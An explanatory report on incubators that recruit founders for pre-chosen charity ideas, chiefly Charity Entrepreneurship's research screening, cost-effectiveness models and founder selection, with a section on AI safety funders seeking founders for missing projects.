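# Recruiting founders for ideas chosen in advance: charity incubators and AI safety incubators

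## What does it mean to recruit a founder for an idea chosen in advance?

Most charities begin with a person who cares about a problem and decides to act on it. For a few, researchers first work out which charity ought to exist, then look for people to found it. The best-known organization that works this way is Ambitious Impact (AIM). Its main program, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), has helped launch more than 50 charities since 2018, on subjects ranging from lead paint to the welfare of farmed fish. Several teams have since tried the same approach for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

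CE's staff look for promising interventions, meaning specific things a charity can do, such as adding iron to flour or texting parents about vaccinations. They then recruit would-be founders, who spend eight weeks trying out different ideas and different co-founders to see which combinations work. Samantha Kagel, AIM's chief executive, explained the method in an interview, Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). (Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds AIM, so this was a friendly interview.)

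### Who picks the idea, and who picks the people

CE is an incubator, which means it helps people start new organizations, while an accelerator helps existing ones grow. Incubators vary a good deal, and the easiest way to sort them is by who picks the idea and who picks the people.

In idea-first incubation, the program picks both the idea and the founders. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is a typical example. When AIM's researchers first looked into childhood lead poisoning, very few people were working on it. CE launched LEEP to help governments cut the sources of lead in their countries, and LEEP now works with governments in more than 40 countries. Founders can still change the plan. Kagel estimates that about a quarter of the organizations depart from CE's initial guidance by the end of the program, for example by revising their theory of change (the account of how their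 work is supposed to achieve its goal) or by launching with three founders instead of two.

In problem-first incubation, the program picks the problem and the founders, and the founders work out how to address the problem. Coefficient Giving has a similar cohort program on the security of AI infrastructure. It lists problems, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or tampering with a model through poisoned data, and looks for "owners" for each, though owners don't have to found anything. An owner of the theft problem might build hardware, write software or audit data centers.

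In founder-first incubation, the program picks promising people, who bring an idea or find one. Y Combinator, the startup program that backed Airbnb and Dropbox early on, works roughly like this. Teams arrive with their own plan, but the program judges them mainly as founders, and a team whose plan fails can look for another. People usually call Y Combinator an accelerator, and some of its companies already have customers when they join, but many are little more than two people and a prototype. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post arguing for more founder support, cites Y Combinator to counter the objection that great founders do fine without support.

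An applicant for an ordinary grant has already chosen the idea and offered to run it. The funder decides only whether to pay for it, and doesn't recruit anyone.

### The case for choosing the idea first

The argument starts with the claim that a charity's program largely determines how much good it does per dollar. In an update on its first six charities, Charity Entrepreneurship called the choice of intervention the most important part of starting a successful charity, reasoning that even excellent execution cannot make a weak intervention one of the best.

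Some of the best evidence on this comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programs that save or improve the most lives for the money. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) compares its predictions for past grants with what happened. Two programs that had both passed careful review turned out very differently. New Incentives pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring their children for vaccination. GiveWell had predicted that an early grant of $17 million to the charity would avert around 4,000 deaths, and now estimates that it averted around 8,000. Dispensers for Safe Water, which installs chlorine dispensers where people collect water, did much worse than expected, with only about a third as many people chlorinating their water as GiveWell had estimated.

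The same results also weaken the claim a little. New Incentives beat its forecast mainly because the program cost about half the expected $40 per child, thanks to economies of scale, the charity's own cost savings and a fall in the Nigerian currency. Nobody could have predicted these factors by studying the intervention. Alex Cohen, whose team led the review, concluded that GiveWell's estimates are noisy, and that a program that scores 8 when the bar is 10 may well deserve funding. If so, advance research is better at ruling out poor interventions than at ranking good ones.

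The next claim is that a good program can lack anyone to run it. Companies get paid for solving real problems and lose customers if they don't. Kagel points out that nonprofits face no such pressure and that far fewer people start them, which leaves easy opportunities untaken. GiveWell's *Charities we'd like to see* (October 2015) made much the same observation. It listed programs that GiveWell already rated highly but for which it had found no promising charity, and compared the list to a request for startups. One example was vitamin A supplements in the Central African Republic, where 139 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five and supplements reached only 40% of children. The list also included micronutrient fortification.

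A program that nobody runs may be one that doesn't work or is too hard to run. GiveWell's list had a separate category for programs that looked particularly challenging. Treating a disease such as malaria, for instance, requires the patient to come to a clinic, someone there to make the right diagnosis, and the drug to be in stock. When GiveWell later paid for a new charity to fortify wheat flour in India, it knew of no other group planning to fill that gap, but it was unsure whether the groups that preferred rice fortification or supplements had good reasons for their choice. A large part of CE's research process has to be working out whether others have overlooked a program or have good reasons to avoid it.

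Finally, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) needs capable people who will found a charity on an idea that isn't theirs, and it has found people willing to do so. *Presenting 2021 Incubated Charities* reports that more than 2,000 applications for that year's program led to 27 graduates and five charities. One early participant, who had always worked in academic settings, wrote for CE that the prospect of building a charity on its research excited her. However, not every recommended idea has found a founder. In the first cohort, 13 people graduated and launched six charities, five of them on ideas CE had selected, but nobody took on two other recommended ideas (feed fortification for laying hens, and research into what campaigners should ask of companies). These figures cannot show whether people with assigned ideas do as well as people with their own, and someone with a strong idea of her own may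 never apply.

### From three early charities to Ambitious Impact

CE grew fairly directly out of GiveWell's list. In 2016 Joey and Katherine Savoie started Charity Science Health, which sent text messages to parents in India when a child's vaccination was due. Davis (2016) announced in *Charity Science* that the team had chosen this idea after six months of research, mainly into the charities that GiveWell wished existed. The evidence looked good at the time. Several trials had found that reminders raised vaccination rates by 8.7 to 17.6 percentage points, though two small pilots had found no significant effect.

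That November the foundation Good Ventures granted the charity $200,000 for its first year, as part of GiveWell's effort to create future top charities. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) notes that the team had little experience in the area, and that its estimate of about $2,000 per life saved was lower than GiveWell's own rough figure of $5,000 to $10,000. GiveWell gave the charity a 15% chance of becoming, or creating, one of its top charities by late 2019.

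GiveWell stopped supporting Charity Science Health in May 2019 and gave several reasons (GiveWell, 2019). A proper trial would have been expensive, and the charity looked no more cost-effective than existing top charities that could still absorb a lot of money. It had also kept changing how it enrolled families, having found hospitals hard to work with. The Savoies, whose abilities had been part of the reason for the earlier grants, had left to run Charity Entrepreneurship (CE). Charity Science Health later merged with Suvita, a vaccination charity from CE's first cohort, according to CE's *Five Lessons Learned by Our Charity Entrepreneurs*.

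Fortify Health went better. A pre-medical student asked Joey Savoie how he could make a difference, and Savoie advised him to found a charity. The student found a co-founder through an advertisement, and they set out to persuade Indian flour mills to add iron and folic acid to their flour. Fortify Health's page *Charity Entrepreneurship* traces the idea to GiveWell's list and to a review by the Charity Science team, which had ranked iron and folic acid fortification among its top five opportunities. In June 2018 the charity received $295,217. Neither founder had worked on such a program, and GiveWell's *Fortify Health* (2018) estimated about a 50% chance that no mill would sign up in the first year. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) recalls that GiveWell was still unsure the program could reach sufficient scale when it made a further grant in 2021. When GiveWell reviewed that grant, it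 found the program roughly twice as cost-effective as projected and renewed its support with $10 million.

New Incentives developed its own idea, although it is usually grouped with these two because GiveWell supported it in the same way. It dates from 2011 and, by its own account, explored several models before arriving at its present program by 2016. GiveWell's *New Incentives* describes a grant of $5,944,203 in November 2017, the first installment of funding to keep the charity running through a randomized trial, and the charity joined GiveWell's top list in November 2020. AIM's website also lists Patrick Stadler, a co-founder of New Incentives, among its people.

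Charity Science Health is a similar case, since the team that did the research also ran the charity. Of the three, only Fortify Health had founders who took up an intervention that others had researched for them. So when Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek set up CE in 2018, they had only one real precedent, which was still very new. They cited GiveWell's grants to Charity Science Health and Fortify Health as evidence that a full-time organization of this kind could do a lot of good. The grants were encouraging, but they were based on what GiveWell hoped the new charities would achieve, and the results came years later.

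The first formal cohort finished in 2019. Its charities worked on tobacco taxes, vaccination, fish welfare, careers in animal advocacy and the study of happiness. By early 2024, Charity Entrepreneurship had launched 31 projects and was also training grantmakers and researchers, so its name no longer covered all its work. In *Ambitious Impact (AIM)* (2024), posted on February 8, Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek announced the new name for the whole organization and kept "Charity Entrepreneurship" for the incubation program. Savoie stepped down as chief executive the following year. Ambitious Impact's *Announcing the new AIM CEO!* (2025) names Kagel as his successor from December 1, 2025, after a search that considered more than 100 candidates. She had run the incubation program for the previous year and a half.

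### Missing organizations in AI safety

AI safety now has its own versions of GiveWell's list. In December 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that no significant project exists for most of the activities that would help, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. His examples include a sturdier system for reporting AI incidents, technology to verify an international treaty on AI, and better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI model should behave). He acknowledges that some work is already under way on a few of these, but considers its scale much too small.

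His team's answer is "active grantmaking". Staff outline the missing organization, headhunt a founder, and persuade that person to take the money, adapting the plan to the founder's strengths as they go. This work starts with an idea and is done for one founder at a time, and it takes far more staff time than waiting for applications. Staff time is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, describes a great deal of money and very few people who can vet projects or find founders for new ones. An incubator would appeal in that situation because a single team could bring on a whole group of founders together.

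In September 2026, Coefficient Giving publicly announced its search for founders. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) treats helping to create needed organizations that don't yet exist as part of a grantmaker's job. Its *Project Tailwind* is an open call for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns". The call comes with a list of wanted initiatives, *Build something important*, but founders may also propose their own, so Tailwind is only partly idea-first. The grants are large by charity standards. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the smallest range from $200,000 to $2 million and the largest can exceed $200 million. By comparison, CE's seed grants were at most $200,000 in 2022, according to Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

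The people who describe this gap are also hiring staff or recruiting founders, so their claims should be treated with some caution. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, and the five funders in the bulletin's table that expect to give the most in 2026 take no general applications. When a field's biggest funders seldom invite open-ended proposals, the field will not receive many good ones.

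The AI safety lists also rest on different evidence from GiveWell's. GiveWell could point to studies of vitamin A and to a country's coverage rate. An initiative joins Coefficient Giving's list when a grantmaker who has thought about the problem wants to fund it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders to expect limited feedback on whether their work is succeeding, in a field whose experts disagree about fundamentals. Ambitious Impact, whose usual subjects are much easier to measure, is trying a new approach for its 2027 animal welfare round. Anyone hoping to fill gaps in AI safety with CE's method therefore needs to know whether organizations that begin with somebody else's idea last, and whether they do enough good to justify the effort. It is harder to know whether anyone can choose the right organization in advance when the problem is poorly understood.

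## How does Charity Entrepreneurship decide which charities should exist?

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) begins a research round with a few hundred ideas for charities and ends with a handful. Its researchers spend a few minutes on most ideas and weeks on the ones that survive. The details change from round to round, but CE's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* describes what the stages generally are and how long each one takes.

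| Stage | Ideas left at the end | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the process and reading about the area | none yet | about 250 |
| Gathering ideas | 200–350 | about 50 |
| Quick ratings | about 60 | about 190 |
| Sorting by evidence, difficulty and cost | about 15 | about 130 |
| Short investigations | 5–10 | about 150 |
| Full reports | 2–4 | 700–900 |
| Implementation reports | 2–3 | 5–30 |

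Charity Entrepreneurship selects about one idea in a hundred and spends roughly half of the working time on the last five to ten. In a similar later round, in late 2022 and early 2023, four staff members and several research fellows took six months to work through more than 300 ideas.

Under its current rules, Ambitious Impact also lets trusted collaborators recommend ideas and applicants to its program bring their own. It tries to judge all the ideas by the same criteria.

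### From a long list to a short one

Researchers build the long list by asking experts and other organizations, reading widely and adding their own ideas. For Charity Entrepreneurship's *Health and Development Policy*, which covered only one subject, they collected 256 ideas from sources such as GiveWell, the World Health Organization and the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by their costs and benefits. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* gives a total of more than 1,000 ideas in four areas for 2020, which the team wanted to cut to around 100.

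An early version of the process gave each idea about 20 minutes. Researchers at Ambitious Impact divided the time among four methods: a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, the views of experts, a scoring table, and a review without preset questions. By 2021 the team had changed this first round of screening. Staff merged similar ideas and looked for problems that would rule out whole groups of them. Two researchers then independently rated each remaining idea in two to twelve minutes, and the team met to decide which quarter of the list to keep.

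These ratings have to be quick because nobody can study 300 ideas in depth. But an idea whose merits take hours to see will probably be rejected at this stage, and nobody will reconsider it in that round.

Researchers spend about an hour and a half on each remaining idea, split equally between the evidence, how hard the charity would be to run, and a simple numerical model. The next stage takes five to ten hours per idea and includes interviewing experts and searching for evidence against the idea.

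### How a weighted factor model works

The scoring table is called a weighted factor model. A researcher lists the options, picks the criteria, decides how much each should count, and adds up the scores. Ambitious Impact teaches the method in its research handbook using the example of choosing which of three novels to take on holiday. The criteria are the book's rating on the website Goodreads (30% of the total), how much the researcher wants to read it (40%), its length (15%) and its physical weight (15%).

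Ratings, minutes and grams don't add up, so the researcher first converts each figure into a z-score:

z = (X − μ) / σ

Here X is the book's figure, μ is the average for all the books and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. A book with an average rating gets 0, and a book one standard deviation above the average gets 1. The researcher reverses the sign for physical weight, since a lighter book is better. The researcher then multiplies each z-score by its criterion's weight and adds the results, which gives 0.09 for Zadie Smith's *White Teeth*, 0.04 for Iain Reid's *Foe* and −0.12 for Julia Quinn's *The Duke and I*.

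*White Teeth* wins narrowly. If the researcher moves five percentage points of weight from quality to appetite, *Foe* wins by 0.14 to 0.07. Results this close reflect the weights more than the books, and the same is true when comparing charities.

For charity ideas in 2019–20, the main criteria in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* were the strength of the idea, the difficulty of carrying it out, side effects, and "limiting factors", meaning whatever would stop the charity from growing, such as a shortage of funders or skilled staff. The method's main attraction is that no single number can dominate the result. If a program would help a billion animals but has almost no chance of working, a calculation that multiplies the two numbers can let the billion outweigh everything else. In a weighted factor model, a high score for scale counts only for its share of the total.

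One weakness of the method is that it turns opinions into numbers that look like measurements. Another is that it gives each criterion the same weight for every idea, even though a criterion that hardly matters for one idea may be decisive for another. The Existential Security Team later used scoring models to look for projects to counter threats to humanity's survival, and came to doubt the models. CE expected its model to make up between a quarter and a half of its overall judgment.

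AIM now uses these models heavily to choose countries. To choose among finished reports, the staff prefer a plain table with a written assessment under each heading, because there are only a few options and a single number would leave out too much.

### How a cost-effectiveness estimate works

A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the good a program does by its cost. To compare a malaria program with a program against depression, researchers need a unit that covers both. The usual one in global health is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. The total for a disease adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with each year of illness multiplied by a "disability weight" between 0 and 1.

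Suppose a disease kills 10 people who would each have lived another 60 years, a loss of 600 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). It also makes 1,000 people ill for half a year with a disability weight of 0.2, which adds 100. A program that prevents all of this for $70,000 costs $100 per DALY. The disability weights come from surveys that ask members of the public which of two people is healthier. Answers agree closely across countries, but they may share the same mistakes. For instance, most people underestimate how well others adapt to blindness compared with depression.

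For programs that raise incomes, AIM counts doublings of a person's yearly consumption. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and well-being seems to rise by about the same amount each time income doubles. A 5% raise is about 0.07 of a doubling. AIM follows GiveWell in treating 2.3 doublings as equal to one DALY, so a 5% raise for about 33 people for a year counts as much as one year of healthy life.

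To estimate a charity's costs, researchers add fixed costs, such as founders' salaries and rent, to the cost of reaching each person. They also include significant costs to others, such as a government that has to distribute donated vaccines. AIM's models cover the charity's whole projected life. Modeling a proposed charity is harder than evaluating an existing program because there are no accounts or results to draw on.

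The effort makes sense if programs differ a lot. AIM's handbook cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that estimates for 108 health interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs prevented per $1,000, with a median of 5. Some of that spread is surely error, though. If 300 ideas were all equally good, random errors in the estimates would still make a few look outstanding, and a researcher who trusted the estimates would choose those. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and AIM mentions it as a reason not to rely too heavily on such estimates. GiveWell found that its own forecasts were noisy, which suggests that even experienced researchers face this problem.

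### What goes into a full report

According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program*, founders receive reports that each take at least 80 hours to produce. Each report's author first sets out the steps by which the charity would improve lives, then checks the evidence for each step.

Sometimes there is plenty of evidence, as in the handbook's review of women's groups that meet to discuss problems in pregnancy and childbirth. In seven trials covering about 119,000 births, the groups cut newborn deaths by 20%. In four trials where more than 30% of pregnant women took part, they cut deaths by 33%. A large-scale version run by the Indian government achieved 24%, which eases the worry that the program works only when researchers run it. The review found little firm evidence that the groups protect older children.

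The author also interviews experts, who can tell researchers things that nobody publishes, such as which programs others tried and gave up on. Interviews are probably the best way to learn whether the field has overlooked an idea or has good reasons to avoid it. AIM is careful about how far it trusts experts, because they tend to favor the methods they specialize in and to dismiss ideas that nobody in their field has considered, a drawback for an organization that looks for neglected ideas. After hundreds of interviews, its researchers also report that many experts won't estimate a program's chance of success or recommend for or against it.

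AIM then looks for countries where the charity could work. For a charity that would campaign for limits on salt in food, an AIM researcher started with every country and scored them on criteria such as deaths and illness from heart disease, salt consumption and existing salt policies. The goal is a list of ten or twenty promising places for the founders to investigate. AIM often caps the z-scores at 2 so that India and China don't come first every time, since a charity that can work in only a few Indian states gains little from the size of the rest of the country.

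The report also contains the cost-effectiveness model and an assessment of whether a new charity could find staff, funding and room to grow. Outside experts review it. If CE recommends the idea, researchers spend up to 30 more hours on an implementation report that helps the founders get started.

At the final meeting in 2021–22, the staff weighed five criteria in order of priority. An idea had to beat a cost-effectiveness bar by a good margin and have few ways to fail. The staff also wanted varied recommendations and strong evidence. Highest expected value came last, so they could choose a safer idea over one with enormous potential.

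CE's bar for cost-effectiveness has changed over time. For health policy in 2021, CE wanted ideas five times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. In the 2022–23 round, the benchmark was the top charities themselves, which CE took to be about ten times as cost-effective as handing out cash, or about $100 per DALY. Under its current rules, AIM requires only "a certain high bar", with no figure, and the team can recommend an idea that is much stronger on some criteria than on others.

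### A worked example: the livelihoods evaluator

In 2024 AIM looked for ways to raise incomes in poor countries and recommended a new charity evaluator, among other ideas. Existing evaluators tend to put more weight on health, so donors who care most about income and education have less guidance. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Establishing a Livelihoods Evaluator* proposes an organization that would find the best programs in these areas and publish recommendations to change where donors give.

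To estimate the cost-effectiveness of a new charity evaluator, CE started with the average amount of money that existing evaluators had directed to charities per year in their first five years, and cut it by 70%. It assumed the money would go to charities about five times as good as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. It gave the new evaluator a 56% chance of success. The result was 56 income doublings per $1,000, well above CE's target.

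Both figures are 56 by coincidence. If a failed evaluator achieves nothing, a successful one must produce 100 doublings per $1,000, because 0.56 × 100 = 56. If GiveWell's top charities are ten times as good as cash and cost $100 per DALY, $1,000 in cash buys about one DALY, or 2.3 doublings. Charities five times as good as cash would produce 11.5 doublings for the same amount, so a successful evaluator would have to move about $9 to them for every dollar it spends on itself. CE found that several existing evaluators had moved between $6 and $31 per dollar, so the assumption is fairly modest. However, those evaluators had succeeded, and CE acknowledges that they probably faced less competition than a newcomer would.

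If the chance of success is 28% instead of 56%, the result falls by half, to 28 doublings per $1,000. (The fall would be smaller if a failing evaluator closed early and stopped spending.) At AIM's exchange rate, the cost rises from about $41 to $82 per DALY, which would still narrowly meet the 2022–23 benchmark. If the evaluator also moved half as much money as CE assumed, the cost would reach about $164 per DALY and the idea would miss that benchmark. It would miss the stricter 2021 bar for health policy even with a 56% chance of success.

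The recommendation depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody can look up. CE drew mainly on theoretical arguments and the record of earlier evaluators. It also surveyed 11 people with relevant experience, who slightly preferred this version of the plan to two others but disagreed about funding, talent and feasibility. Another uncertainty is what donors would have done without the evaluator. An evaluator that moves a gift from one good charity to a slightly better one adds only the difference between the two.

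CE called the calculation fairly conservative, and it may well be right that moving money costs little compared with the sums moved. The project became Better Futures Guide, a charity that Ambitious Impact now lists among the successes of its 2024 research.

### What the process favors and what it misses

The evaluator was an unusual recommendation because the process works best when somebody has already run trials. If the trials are good, a researcher can adjust the measured effect for a new country and calculate from there, though the adjustment can still go wrong. Vitamin supplements work in much the same way wherever people lack the vitamin, but a program that tries to change behavior may depend on motivated teachers or on a misconception that people elsewhere don't share. The Maternal Health Initiative, a CE charity that has since closed, relied on a large body of research that proved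 unreliable in practice.

The process also needs measurable outcomes, both to make the estimate and to show the founders later whether the charity is working. It also needs a common unit, which is harder to find for animals than for people. AIM's suffering-adjusted days combine the length and intensity of an animal's pain with judgments about how much that species can feel. When AIM updated the method in June 2026, the commenter Vasco Grilo pointed out that under its figures, 16 hours of "hurtful" pain was as bad as 20 minutes of "excruciating" pain, such as severe burns over much of the body. Grilo thought practically everyone would choose the 16 hours. AIM replied that it would not focus much on such conversions in the near future, partly because it had struggled to find numbers it was happy with.

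All this favors programs with one large, direct effect. Family planning, by contrast, can affect the health of mothers and children, family income, women's independence and more. Each extra effect takes about as much work to model as the last, so researchers leave some out, which makes the program look worse than it is. AIM's handbook also acknowledges a bias toward quick results, which disadvantages slow policy changes and infrastructure.

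The charities CE has launched fit this pattern. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that smaller organizations delivering a service directly had been CE's "bread and butter". They often do a lot of good per dollar but are hard to expand to a whole country. She wants more ideas with the reach of LEEP, which works through governments. She is also interested in programs that help in two fields at once, such as health and climate, and might be worthwhile overall even if they don't meet the standard in either field alone.

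AIM has started to look in that direction. Its research in 2026 includes ways to strengthen national health systems. For its new work on economic growth, it plans to be more exploratory and to consider energy, infrastructure, migration, the money migrants send home, and uses of AI in poorer countries. For animal welfare, it will try starting with problems rather than finished ideas.

Ideas of this size often have the fewest trials behind them. Researchers can't randomly assign energy policies to countries, for example. A tax on sugary drinks, which AIM recently recommended, is an intermediate case. Studies show that such taxes reduce consumption, but a founder can't learn from them whether a particular finance ministry will pass one. More of the estimate then comes from someone's guess about the chance of success, as it did for the livelihoods evaluator.

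### Will good ideas run out?

CE has already searched many of the obvious areas and presumably took the best ideas first. Coefficient Giving asked Kagel whether good ideas were getting harder to find, as some economists have argued about scientific research. She said she saw no risk of running out soon, because the world's problems are enormous and both the problems and the possible solutions keep changing. New evidence can make a previously rejected idea good enough to pursue. Charities also discover related problems that they have no time to tackle, and a program that works in one country can move to another. After Ansh successfully brought "kangaroo care" (skin-to-skin contact for premature babies) to hospitals in India, AIM launched a second organization to do the same in Nigeria.

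So far, the number of recommendations has stayed close to the five or six a year that CE used to advertise. Ambitious Impact's *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* presents four for the September 2026 program, with about two more expected. The four are the sugar tax, mobile contraception clinics, better access to pain relief for seriously ill people, and guided self-help for depression.

A steady number of ideas doesn't prove that the ideas are as good as before, especially now that AIM gives no figure for its bar. The self-help idea borrows its approach from Kaya Guides, another charity that AIM incubated, just as the Nigerian project borrows from Ansh. Kagel can fairly cite both as cases of one charity leading to another, but an incubator running short of new ideas would also repeat its earlier successes. Repeating them may still be a good use of money, since a program with a working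 example is less risky than a new one.

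## How are founders selected, paired and funded?

In early 2023 a third-year college student in Arizona with no experience in global health applied to CE's program after the deadline. The student mainly wanted to find out which skills to build before trying again, but CE offered a place. The student went through the program in early 2024 and launched Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public health facilities in Nigeria. *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship*, the founder's account, describes exercises the student devised as training, such as finishing work for a disliked class a day early to practice meeting self-imposed deadlines, and thinking up ten charity ideas under a time limit.

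### The application

Applicants now go through five stages, which Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) says should take no more than ten hours in total. The first is a form that takes up to half an hour and asks for a CV, multiple-choice answers and two short written answers. Those who pass spend about three hours on a test task, comparing their best career options using a method CE supplies. The last three stages are a recorded half-hour interview, another three-hour task on skills that matter in founding a charity, and an hour-long Zoom call about how the applicant handles evidence and thinks about impact. CE hides applicants' identities from the assessors where it can. For the program that starts in February 2027, applications closed on September 13, 2026, and offers go out on December 14.

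Charity Entrepreneurship's *Most Common Reasons People Do Not Get Into the CE Program* (2021) reports several thousand applications a year for about 20 places. A normal CE cohort has 10 to 15 people. According to CE's trustees' report (2025), staff still sift thousands of applications to fill 10 to 20 places in each program. Although CE is known for its research, recruitment took about 23% of staff time that year and research about 20%.

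In 2021, CE most often rejected applicants because their own ideas were weaker than CE's. Others had never run a project independently, did poorly on the test tasks, or were too inflexible about what they would work on. Of the roughly 50 strongest applicants it rejected, some insisted on living in a particular place, seemed hard to work with, or would have preferred another job.

About two of the 20 people accepted each year brought their own idea, and CE concluded that getting in this way was about ten times harder. That follows only if equal numbers of people applied with and without an idea, and CE didn't give those numbers. The policy varies by round. Ambitious Impact closed the September 2026 cohort to people who already had their own idea for a global health charity. In *Impactful Philanthropy*, Charity Entrepreneurship expected more applicants than usual to bring their own idea to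 a summer round on improving philanthropy.

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) reported that its first formal intake, in 2019, drew 145 applications and led to 17 offers and 13 participants. Staff spent about 213 hours on selection, or an hour and a half per applicant. Interview scores had a correlation of about 0.59 with acceptance, and test-task scores about 0.47, but staff used those scores to decide whom to accept, so the correlations don't show which stage was better at finding good founders. Interview and test-task scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other, so the two probably measure different abilities, as CE intended.

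The first intake also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. About 30% of applicants said they knew little or nothing about it, and CE accepted none of them. Joey Savoie later said he had focused too much on the movement, and AIM now recruits more widely.

### Trying out partners and ideas

The full-time program lasts eight weeks. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How It Works* describes five weeks for finding a partner and an idea, then three for turning the idea into a proposal. Two of the first five weeks are in London and the other three are online.

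During those five weeks, participants work in pairs on short projects, often two a day, and keep changing partners. They might draft a budget, compare countries or plan how to measure a charity's results. Charity Entrepreneurship has counted 42 such projects in a program. The projects teach the skills a founder needs and let participants find out whether they work well together and which ideas they like. Each week, participants tell the staff which partners and ideas they prefer, which the staff consider when setting the next week's pairs. Toward the end, the staff recommend teams based on those preferences and on which combinations seem likely to do the most good.

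Participants choose from a list that often has more ideas than there are teams. For the February 2026 cohort, Charity Entrepreneurship offered six new ideas and two left over from earlier rounds. A cohort of 10 to 15 people makes five to seven pairs, so at least one of the eight ideas was likely to go unused, even if it was good.

Participants pay nothing and usually receive around £2,000 a month for living costs. For the 2027 animal welfare round, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* lists a stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month, or up to $10,000 for people with higher needs, plus three funded months to explore an approach. Anyone who ends up without a charity gets two more months of stipend and help finding a job, which makes it easier to turn down a bad match.

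### The pitch to funders

In the last three weeks, each team writes a proposal with a plan and a budget. CE's staff comment on it and send it to the seed network, a group of about 30 individual donors. The donors have a week to read the proposals, question the founders and decide what to fund.

Seed grants have averaged about £100,000. The four charities launched in autumn 2024 raised $647,000, or about $162,000 each. The five launched the following spring raised a little over $650,000, or about $130,000 each. CE now advertises grants of $150,000 to $190,000. The money is meant to last about a year, and funding for later years is often harder to raise.

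Coefficient Giving says that roughly 85% of participants get funding, while CE usually says that about 95% of projects do. Both can be true, because a participant who never joins a team has no project to pitch. If funded and unfunded teams are about the same size, the figures imply that about 89% of participants reach the pitch (0.85 ÷ 0.95). CE's home page, *Become a charity entrepreneur*, gives the 95% as a share of participants, but it is more plausible as a share of projects.

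Even the 85% figure can only apply to recent cohorts, because the 27 graduates of 2021 launched five charities, which at two founders each would account for only ten of them. An older CE page gave the success rate for projects as "over 80%" for the years since 2019, so that rate seems to have risen too.

A seed grant is weak evidence that a particular charity is good. If donors fund 95% of what they see, most of the selection has already happened, first in the application and then in the weeks of trial projects. Donors also rely on CE's reputation. In Ambitious Impact's *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025), a public question-and-answer session, Savoie said he knew several funders who preferred AIM's charities to identical ones from elsewhere. He thought the program might give its charities too much of an advantage.

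### What CE thinks makes a good founder

Savoie has said that, of everything AIM can track, the co-founders are "easily the most predictive" of how a charity turns out. The best co-founders are good at solving problems, persistent and strongly motivated by impact. Academics have generally struggled in the program and entrepreneurs have done well. Savoie used to overrate experience in a charity's field and underrate hard work. Kagel also looks for people who respond well to setbacks and get along with partners and funders, though she doesn't expect both co-founders to be equally strong.

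Savoie's finding and CE's earlier claim that the choice of intervention matters most can both be true, because CE's founders choose among ideas that have all passed the same research process. If those ideas are all fairly good, differences between them can't explain much of the difference in results, even if a badly chosen idea would have ruined any of the charities. The finding is about who does best with a researched idea and doesn't measure how much the research contributed.

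Savoie gave his reasons in *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, which he posted for Charity Entrepreneurship on May 19, 2023. A charity's founders make hundreds of choices, and he thinks a few wrong ones can make it fail. For example, a great team with a great idea may still launch in the wrong country. A modest difference in judgment can therefore make a large difference to the result. If a charity has to get ten separate decisions right, founders who are right 90% of the time get through all ten about 35% of the time, while founders who are right 80% of the time do so only about 11% of the time.

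One of his examples is Fortify Health, the flour fortification charity. Early on, it had the chance to run a different program with government support, which would have been safer and easier to fund but less cost-effective. The founders turned it down. Savoie guesses that 95% of nonprofits would have accepted.

### How well can CE predict success?

When a reader of the post asked how easily CE could spot successful founders in advance, the reply was that its selection system was "about 0.7 correlated with charity outcomes two years later", a correlation that would be exceptional for any hiring process.

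A correlation of 1 would mean that the selection scores predicted the results perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help in making a straight-line prediction. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the results that the scores account for, which here is 0.7² = 0.49, or about half. The rest comes from factors the scores don't capture, which could include the idea, the country, the funding and luck. The typical error in predictions that use the scores would still be about 71% as large as the error from guessing the average for every charity, because √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71.

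The figure also rests on very few charities. *Who is a good fit for a career in nonprofit entrepreneurship*, a recruiting post from around that time, says CE had incubated 27. With 27 cases, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.85, so the scores could account for anywhere from a fifth to nearly three quarters of the variance. The real sample must have been smaller, because charities launched after spring 2021 didn't yet have two years of results.

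CE can only check its predictions for people it accepted. Leaving out weak applicants usually lowers a correlation, so the scores may be better at telling strong applicants from weak ones than the 0.7 correlation implies. But CE can't tell how many good founders it turns away. The founder of Access to Medicines Initiative thinks CE rejects good people more often than it accepts bad ones. That may be true, but the founder was accepted and so is not well placed to judge.

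CE's assessments may also be biased, because CE picks the founders, trains them and recommends them to donors, then assesses their charities largely from data that the charities report. Staff who were impressed by someone at the interview may later judge that person's results more generously. If the assessment gives any credit for raising money, CE can also help bring about the success it predicted, because its opinion influences funders.

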